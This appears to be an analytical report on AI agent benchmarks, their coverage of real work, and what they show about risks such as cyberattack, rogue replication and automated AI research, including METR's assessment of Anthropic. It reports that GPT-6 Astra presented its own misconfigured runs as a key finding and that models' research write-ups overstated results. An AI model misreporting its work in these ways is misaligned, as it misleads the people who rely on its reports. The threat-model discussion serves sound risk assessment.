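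Sun and colleagues found that GDPval has tasks in 16 of their 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index has tasks in 14. Sixteen earlier benchmarks together miss 13 fields. Agents' Last Exam was built from the list of 55 and covers all of them, but the public set meant to represent every field has only 55 tasks, or about one per field. Failing a field's only task is weak evidence about an agent's ability in that field. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field, and SemiAnalysis obtained them from 14 specialist suppliers. If an agent solves 20% of 19 tasks, the standard error is still about 9 percentage points.

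### Who judges the work

GDPval's graders work in the occupation whose work they judge. They see the request and reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

GDPval's headline figure counts ties as well as wins, so parity with professionals is above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie and the agent were exactly as good as the professional, it would win 45% and tie 10%, scoring 55%. The best model's 47.6% in 2025 was therefore more than 2.4 percentage points below parity.

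For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, or checklists of criteria, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators instead compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of consistent judgement because nearly all the agents' work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

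Agents' Last Exam gives each agent a virtual computer with professional software and usually scores its work in two stages. In a machining task, a program might first check whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. The agent gets zero if it would; otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the design. This answers the complaint that tests of computer use rarely examine the engineering quality of the result.

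Grading by people is expensive, so the team behind the Remote Labor Index built an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the team tuned the judge to match human decisions on four older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
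|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One project shows how such errors can arise. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work agents can do.

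### Results so far

Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval in 2025, mainly because its documents and slides looked good, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Many of GPT-5's failures were easy to prevent. OpenAI raised the model's success rate against professionals by five percentage points with a general prompt to turn its files into images and check the layout. Both models are now more than a year old.

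The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 6 of the 240 projects in October 2025 to 38 (15.8%) in July 2026, achieved by Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives 16.1% instead and explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

Better scaffolds explain part of the increase. The newer agents worked in pairs, with one acting as a demanding client and sending work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5, which costs more per token, had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two new models had $50. Even so, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with a similar scaffold, so the model itself probably made a large difference.

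The index also reports how much money each agent would have earned. A few expensive projects account for much of the total value of about $144,000. The median price is $200, so an agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most $24,000, a sixth of the total.

Agents' Last Exam directly tests whether skill at the command line carries over to other fields. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but fully completed only 23.3% of 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that also run on Linux. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and traced about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used dedicated software.

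The gap between 82% and 23.3% also reflects how Sun and colleagues chose their tasks. They wanted long, difficult work, and their hardest group consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so a low average on that group does not mean that agents can do equally little of an ordinary working week. But the analysis of failures suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the gap, since better programming alone would not supply the knowledge the agents lacked.

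Even two broad benchmarks can rank the same models differently. On the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 24.0% and Fable 5 in Claude Code completed 22.0%, a difference of about three tasks that could easily be chance. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, which is too large a difference to be chance. Fable 5's advantage there may be specific to visual work or to what human judges like, and its larger budget may have helped.

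The GDPx results are a similar reason for caution about rankings based on software. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, although Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. Some models score lower in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment because they have safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and allows partial marks for work in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. The second is closer to a measure of ability, but a biology company choosing a model should use the first, because it cannot benefit from abilities that a classifier blocks.

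SemiAnalysis made GDPx hard so that future models would have room to improve. Like the hardest part of Agents' Last Exam, it is better for comparing models than for estimating what share of legal or chip-design work they could do.

### Epoch AI tests agents on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task. In October, Epoch AI released the first Epoch Automation Reports, a test of six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

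This set-up avoids some weaknesses of the larger benchmarks. Agents had to find relevant information among ordinary working files, and the organisation that needed the work set the standard. But all 11 tasks came from a single research group, so the results are a case study and can't be used as an estimate for knowledge work in general. Much of the work also concerns AI, which models may know better than a shipping company's procedures.

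Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. They did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Models with publicly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

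When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Such a mistake can badly distort a result. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly with enough room. If the limit cuts off a random 22% of its answers, it appears to get only about 62% right. A reader of the report could conclude that the model is much weaker than it is, even if Astra did every later step of the analysis correctly.

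Astra's mistake is also hard to detect with an automatic test, because the program ran and produced a complete set of results. An experienced researcher would probably have wondered why so many runs had no answer and checked the settings before interpreting the results. A benchmark that supplies a working experiment and asks only for the analysis would miss this weakness.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from its test and now partly automates the step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark difficult but makes progress look slower. Suppose a new model completes two of a test's ten tasks perfectly and averages 60% on the rest, for an overall score of 68%. If the evaluators drop the two completed tasks, the score falls to 60%, even though the agent can now take over more of the work.

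In the November test mentioned earlier, Hong found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard either. Agents may still have improved, because a model can meet many more rubric items without meeting the standard.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the value

An agent that averages 65% might complete 65 out of 100 tasks perfectly and fail the other 35 entirely, or it might meet 65% of the criteria on all 100 and complete none. A company that can tell which tasks will succeed could give some of its work to the first agent, but a person would always have to finish the second agent's work. The agents at Epoch AI were closer to the second case. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of the results if a human had submitted them.

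Agents' Last Exam reports both average scores and the share of tasks with full marks. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in Codex:

| Difficulty | Average score | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest group (67 tasks) | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| One or more tasks per field (55 tasks) | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Hardest group (38 tasks) | 11.2% | 0% |

Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. On the easiest group, a simpler scaffold that Sun and colleagues built for the same model had a higher average score (67.4%) but fully completed fewer tasks (32.8%).

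Partial work can still save time, depending on what is missing. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours and its rubric has 20 items that each take half an hour. An agent's draft meets 13 of them, or 65%, and a person needs an hour to check it. If the other seven items can be added separately, checking and finishing the draft takes 4.5 hours instead of ten. But if one of the missing items is a sound experimental design, the person may have to redo nearly everything, and the draft saves little or no time. If nobody notices the flaw, the report may be worse than having none.

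Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives a similar example. A client who moved out of her home in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that on either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. That deadline could matter more than the choice between the two dates, because missing it could cost her up to $37,500 at a tax rate of 15%.

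Counting the rubric criteria that agents meet across different attempts is even less informative about finished work. *JobBench* (2026), which covers 35 occupations, ran several agents repeatedly and kept a task only if more than 90% of its criteria were each met in at least one attempt. Across the final benchmark, the figure was 95.4%. This shows that agents can meet most of the criteria separately, not that any agent can meet them together. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, ten attempts will almost certainly meet each criterion at least once, but the chance that a particular attempt meets all 20 is about 1 in 27,000.

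A strict pass mark can also make agents look worse than the people they might replace. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test in which 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified, clearly defined accounting tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts on four tasks. Each attempt took it less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The study comes from Mercor, which sells evaluations and expert work to AI developers, and four tasks are too few to represent accounting. But it shows why a rubric needs a human baseline, since a score of 65% would fail by Epoch AI's standard yet be well above the accountants' average.

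### How near parity and 2.5% can both be right

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval as showing near parity in tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The Remote Labor Index includes far more 3D models, animation and audio, which agents have to produce with specialised programs. Sun and colleagues also found large differences between fields within Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged roughly 55 to 85% in computational mathematics but less than 25% in education.

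The amount of work in a project also matters, but agents' success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as human hours rise. If anything, they rise slightly. Agents still cannot do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that take people hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate time horizons for the index. These results are strong evidence against applying METR's time-horizon method to all remote work. They also mean that the difference between 7 hours on GDPval and 28.9 hours on the index cannot by itself explain the gap in scores.

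A more likely difficulty is that many freelance projects need several results that fit together. The bathroom project required an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the same room. One failed part can spoil the whole project, as with the essential steps of a job. GDPval tasks can also involve many files, but they are typically more limited pieces of office work.

The standards also differ. In GDPval, the agent succeeds if a grader prefers its report to the professional's, even when a client would send both back, and fails if the grader prefers the professional's, even when a client would gladly pay for either. Judging by acceptance is stricter in the first case and more lenient in the second. OpenAI could measure the effect by asking its graders to rank the reports and also say whether they would use each one without changes.

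The context given to agents explains less of this gap, because both benchmarks include a full brief and the necessary files. Context matters more in the comparison with Epoch AI's test, where agents had to work out what was relevant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context, so GDPval's standard scores probably overstate how well the same models would do with a two-line request from a manager.

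How much remote work agents could take over in 2025 depended on the kind of work, so neither GDPval's 47.6% nor the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% applied to every company. GDPval was more relevant to a company whose staff mostly write reports from complete instructions, and the Remote Labor Index to one that commissions animations and product designs. A company with both kinds of work would have needed a separate success rate for each, weighted by its own spending.

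### What these benchmarks still omit

None of the five benchmarks includes much contact with colleagues or clients. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude work that depends on it, and Epoch AI allowed no human help. The benchmarks therefore leave out difficult parts of many jobs, such as finding out what a client really wants or persuading another department to release data. The lack of human contact could also make agents look less useful than they are, as with METR's rejected patches, because an agent on the Remote Labor Index gets feedback only from another AI agent.

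The benchmarks also end when the agent hands in its work. A marketing manager is responsible for whether a campaign attracts customers months later, and an architect must handle problems that builders discover on site. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose quality can be judged only after a wait, such as improving a website's position in search results. Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours, though their experts' projects took days or weeks. Agents may need much less time than people to produce the same files, but a five-hour run cannot show whether they notice problems that emerge over several months.

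ORGWorld, a newer benchmark, tests a little of this continuing responsibility by simulating nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The best agents can therefore often manage changing duties for a simulated day, but real organisations have less consistent rules, and an employee's decisions can cause trouble weeks later.

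All five benchmarks leave out physical work. That is reasonable for testing software agents, but it limits what readers can infer from the scores about whole occupations. For example, a nurse's paperwork might make a good GDPval task, but an agent that did it perfectly would still leave most of the nurse's work undone.

Benchmarks leave out the choice of what to work on, and this is the hardest omission to fix because a designer has to set a task before anyone can score it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval gives precise instructions, whereas in real work it often takes effort to figure out what a task involves. Epoch AI's research-design tasks come closer because agents had to propose experiments. The agents could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. However, Epoch AI had already decided that the subject was worth studying.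 A research manager also has to decide which projects to stop and which to leave to someone else, and the value of those decisions may not become clear for years.

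## Whether benchmarks represent the tasks that matter for risk

An agent can be too unreliable for a company's routine work and still be dangerous. The tasks that matter for risk are those that could lead to severe harm if an agent did them or helped a person do them. They include attacking computer systems, helping someone cause biological harm and influencing large numbers of people. Automating AI research is another, because AI that speeds up its own development could outpace work on making it safe.

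The tasks that matter for risk are a different target population from economically valuable work, although the two overlap. For example, ordinary day-to-day work at an AI company belongs to both.

Employment and wages are poor weights for the tasks that matter for risk. Suppose an evaluator gives equal weight to 10,000 kinds of task, one of which is dangerous. If the last agent always failed at the dangerous task and the next always succeeds, the average success rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. Someone choosing safeguards would need to know about that change, even though it is negligible for estimating how much work agents can do.

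Risk assessors also need a different part of the uncertainty range. They need to know how capable an agent might be at most, whereas a company delegating work needs to know what the agent will probably manage, or what it will manage at worst. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a cautious manager would plan for 5.3 hours and a cautious assessor for 66. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it mainly tried to set an upper limit on the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. It did so because some dangers can arise inside a company before it releases a model.

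### What software tasks cover

That evaluation dealt with two threats: the automation of AI research and development, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control. Either would require an agent to write code, run experiments or manage servers, so software and machine-learning tasks are a sensible test for both. METR says it designed its datasets to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, and it prioritizes time-horizon measurements that help assess risks from autonomous AI. Convenience explains part of the skew toward software in agent benchmarks, but the choice of software was deliberate for these threats.

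The same tasks say much less about other dangers:

| Risk | What software and research benchmarks test | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Writing code, running and analysing experiments | Choosing questions, noticing that a result makes no sense |
| Cyberattack | Reading unfamiliar code, finding faults, using a command line | Defenders who react, mistakes that expose the attacker |
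| Help with biological harm | Some data analysis | Laboratory work by a person who follows the model's advice |
| Large-scale influence | Software for producing and sending messages | How people respond to the messages |

METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and an agent that can find faults in unfamiliar code has some of the skills an attacker needs. But on a real network, defenders may notice a clumsy attempt, block it and repair the weakness, and METR's tasks rarely include such setbacks. A good score could therefore exaggerate the danger to a well-defended bank while giving a fair idea of the danger to a small firm that never updates its software.

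In biology, what matters is how much more a person can achieve in the laboratory with a model's help, which software benchmarks don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. That is four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. Even so, a coding benchmark or a written biology exam could not have replaced the trial, because neither involves physical laboratory work.

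Influence requires another kind of success. A message that changes the mind of one reader in 1,000 fails 99.9% of the time, but if ten million people read it, it changes 10,000 minds. A coding benchmark can show whether an agent could build the system that sends the messages. To learn how often the messages persuade, researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after they read them.

### One success among many failures

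Valuable work and harmful acts can also require very different success rates. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent completes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). An employer who has to check every result for mistakes may find such an agent useless.

Suppose an attacker needs just one success from an agent that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts. The probability that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

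| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The first agent is not nearly ready for work despite scoring 90% on the steps of its job, and the second can still do harm despite succeeding in only 5% of its attacks. The same benchmark score can also overstate a single agent's economic usefulness and understate its risk. If a job and an attack each consist of ten steps, and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, it has a 35% chance of finishing the job in one attempt but a 72% chance of at least one successful attack in three independent attempts.

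How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether they can recognise success. A thief who tries a stolen password knows at once whether it works. But if an agent returns 50 plans, of which two or three are sound, and the attacker cannot tell which, the 92% chance of at least one success is much less useful, because testing each plan could take weeks.

Retrying also helps an attacker less when a failed attempt can get them shut out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker then gets another try after 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of attempts, and the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (1 − 0.855), or about 34%. Compared with unlimited retries, monitoring cuts the attacker's chances by almost two-thirds in this example, although the agent is no less capable.

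Real attempts at the same task are rarely independent. GPT-5 failed about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon on every attempt. An average success rate of 5% could mean that an agent has a 5% chance against every target, or that it has a 50% chance against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. At least one of fifty attempts against a randomly chosen target would succeed 92% of the time in the first case but only 10% of the time in the second. An attacker who can choose among many targets could expect to succeed in either case, because even in the second case one target in ten is weak.

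Evaluators can estimate these chances only if they run agents often enough. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs 74% of the time, and readers could mistake a rare ability for no ability. More runs on the same task do little to help evaluators judge performance on other kinds of work, as explained earlier, but they are valuable when a single success would be dangerous.

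Employers can benefit from repeated attempts too. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try a fix 20 times and keep the version that passes. The benefit depends more on how easily the user can discard failures than on whether the user is honest or malicious. AI research includes many tasks where failures are easy to discard and many where they have lasting consequences.

### Testing agents on AI research

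Agent benchmarks should represent the automation of AI research better than they represent other risks, because so many of their tasks come from that field. Kinniment and colleagues designed METR's November 2026 update with this use in mind. They found that time horizons on a suite with harder tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original trend.

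The models did worse on the update's judgement tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and it has no hidden test to pass. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how an agent might score well without having it. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed.

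Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

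In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These tests are small. Epoch AI used one invention and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and the agents might have done better on other problems. But in both tests, and in METR's update, agents were better at carrying out research than at judging it. They would have looked far more capable if they had only had to write and run the code. A benchmark such as RE-Bench, which supplies the question and the scoring rule, mostly measures that ability. It can therefore be a good guide to how much engineering agents can take over, but a poor guide to whether they could run a research programme.

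Agents may still speed up AI research despite these failures. A new training method has a measurable result, so researchers can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Suppose a human invention cuts the computing needed to train a model by 20%, and an agent finds an idea with 15% of that benefit, a cut of 3%. The agent's idea looks poor by comparison, but 20 such ideas that worked together would cut computing by 46% (1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>). In practice, some would interfere with one another, and someone would have to remove those whose benefits the agent had exaggerated.

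If an agent's attempt at a task costs $2,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40,000 on average. That is far too much for a routine report but a small price for a method that saves $1 million of computing. A company with a large budget for experiments can therefore use an agent that fails too often to be of use to most employers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another way to study the automation of AI research is to measure whether AI companies are progressing faster. METR did this at Anthropic, using interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of access to internal data between mid-August and late October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, which was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed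 that AI was responsible for much of the increase.

The estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

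METR's estimate is limited to "well specified tasks". The published measure of progress is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. If Anthropic's training favours tasks that a program can check, AECI could rise faster than before while ability at open-ended work improved at its old pace. The scale also has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points in a year need not mean twice the progress.

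Besides this index, METR saw Anthropic's data on several stages of training, the compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts. Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

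The redactions affect the most disputed parts of the assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, notes that they include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that they cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, of which METR found no sign. The case is weaker without the internal data, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged.

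Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR did keep the right to tell readers when its findings depended on hidden evidence, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's conclusions are more credible than a statement from Anthropic alone would be, but less credible than a published analysis, especially since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

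The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has tied its safety commitments to it. According to Cotra, the company's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic meets if overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimated range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to confirm this, since a factor of 1.3 would be well below the threshold.

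The policy also has an earlier warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Neither threshold requires an agent that can do research alone, so Anthropic could cross both while agents kept failing Epoch AI's test.

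### How research can speed up while agents fail at it

People can supply the judgement that agents lack. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week on well-defined work, such as writing code and running experiments, and 20% on choosing questions and interpreting results. Suppose also that agents make the first part ten times as fast and don't help with the second. The week's work then takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 28% of the time, so the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast. The same agents would fail every time if an evaluator gave them the whole job, because they lack the judgement for the second part.

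Anthropic's code output is consistent with a large gain of this sort. By the second quarter of 2026, its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Under one simple assumption, coding and other work contribute equally, and output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain is smaller if AI-written code is more verbose. Kwa gives this as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

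Cotra instead infers the speed-up of researchers from the overall pace of progress. Capabilities grow both because companies use more computing for training and because researchers find ways to use it better. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double to four units while computing still contributes one, researchers must contribute three, triple what they did before. If researchers used to contribute two-thirds of the total, their contribution must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a two- to threefold range to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

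Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. Without extra computing, doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out faster, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour is currently sped up about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

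This estimate depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting point. With the same two starting mixes, and before allowing for discoveries running out, an overall acceleration of 1.3 requires 2.1 to 2.6 times the labour, while an acceleration of 3 requires 16 to 25 times. The staff reports only weakly support the middle of that range, because people who use AI tend to judge their own speed-up poorly.

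A tenfold speed-up would also be hard to reconcile with agents that are useless at judgement. If judgement made up even 15% of the original work and people still did it at their old speed, they could work at most about 6.7 times as fast overall, however good the agents became at the rest. Either judgement takes up less of researchers' time than that, agents already help with it, or the true speed-up is less than tenfold. Tests in which agents work alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they leave out the researcher, who might need only a few good suggestions from an agent.

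Even excellent results on research tasks would not show how much faster AI would improve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Benchmarks of research tasks bear mainly on the first step. The second could yield less if agents produce ideas faster than the company can test them. Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the view that a shortage of computing prevents any large speed-up, since progress has already doubled, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained so far, so even agents as good as the best human researchers would have to wait for a larger computer.

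## What evidence would justify generalising

Generalising from a benchmark to other work depends on several premises, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Premise | Study that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers the target work in known proportions | Random sampling from a log of real work | Common tasks in the log have no counterpart in the test |
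| Agents do as well on a type of task at work as in the test | The same tasks under test and working conditions | Success drops when agents get the original request and files |
| Other tasks, runs and graders would give a similar score | A generalizability study | A new grader reverses the ranking |
| Scores in tested fields predict results in an untested field | A recorded forecast, then a field trial | The result falls outside the forecast range |

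### Sampling from real work

An evaluator can draw tasks at random from a log of what people did, such as an insurer's closed claims or a software team's tickets, instead of inventing them. Every task in the log then has a known chance of selection, so the sample can be used to estimate an agent's success rate on the whole log.

Simple random samples contain few examples of rare work. If 5% of a company's tasks are long and messy, a sample of 200 will include only about ten of them. An evaluator can instead use a stratified sample, dividing the company's task log by occupation, length and messiness and sampling each group separately. They could take 100 long, messy tasks and 100 others, then reweight the results by each group's true share. Someone should label how messy each task is before any agent tries it, because a labeller who has seen the results may be tempted to call a task messy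 because agents failed it.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built a coding benchmark from a random sample of 20,000 anonymised sessions logged from the online traffic of coding agents in June and July 2026. Of these sessions, 14,603 concerned code. From these they chose 300 candidates with a similar mix of requests, then narrowed them to 129 tasks. The candidates cover a wider range of work than SWE-bench.

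Shi and colleagues chose the final tasks partly for how well they distinguish between agents. Tasks that every agent completes, or that every agent fails, don't do this. Removing them makes comparisons sharper, but the average score no longer estimates the share of real requests that an agent can handle. An evaluator who wants both can keep a random sample alongside the selected tasks.

The choice of usage log matters too. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those, developers switched between asking about code, planning, reviewing and other work. Long sessions from three public collections had markedly different patterns. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single pattern is realistic for everyone, so benchmark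 designers should state which use they want to represent.

### Work that never reaches the log

These studies sampled only work that people had already given to AI. Suppose employees delegate 30% of their tasks, and an agent succeeds on 80% of those but would succeed on only 40% of the rest. The success rate in the AI log would be 80%, but the rate for all the work would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. Logging more delegated tasks would not correct this difference.

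Evaluators can avoid the problem by sampling from records that exist whether or not anyone used AI, such as tickets, case files or invoices. But these records miss unplanned work, such as calming a customer or helping a colleague. To find it, researchers can contact employees at random moments and ask what they are doing. This method weights tasks by the time they take. If someone does one four-hour task and four one-hour tasks in a day, the long task is a fifth of the tasks but half of the working time.

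Unknown outcomes can cause a similar bias. OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September figures on delegated research. If a fifth of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on half of the others, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Publishing the number of uncertain cases would let readers calculate this range.

### Confidential files and missing context

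Real work often contains personal data or trade secrets. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes a way to avoid releasing them. Its designers analysed the mix of real requests, then built new tasks with a similar mix from code changes and business scenarios, without reusing any user's request. This protects users, but the new tasks match the real ones only in the features that the designers recorded. If real requests often depend on an unwritten company rule and the designers did not record this, the new tasks may be easier than the real ones.

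Alternatively, the evaluator can run the agent inside the company's systems and publish only the results. Outsiders then cannot check individual tasks, but an independent auditor could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

Logs also rarely preserve everything a worker had at the start of a session. Shi and colleagues used AI agents to reconstruct the original files and software from each session's record, then repeated the recorded commands and compared the results with the originals. Human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed file sets, and the repeated commands had an average agreement score of 0.92 out of 1. Evaluators who drop the tasks they cannot reconstruct may lose the messiest ones, so they should report how the dropped tasks differ from the rest.

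To measure how much context matters, an evaluator can give an agent the same tasks under two sets of conditions. Suppose it completes 70 of 100 tasks with tidy instructions and selected files, but only 50 when it starts from the original email and the company's shared drive. Since the tasks are the same, the evaluator can attribute most of the 20-point drop to the working conditions. The agent must have no memory of its first attempt at a task when it makes the second.

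### How many tasks are enough

For a success rate p measured on n independent tasks, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at a success rate of 50%:

| Independent tasks | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31 percentage points |
| 14 | 26 |
| 100 | 10 |
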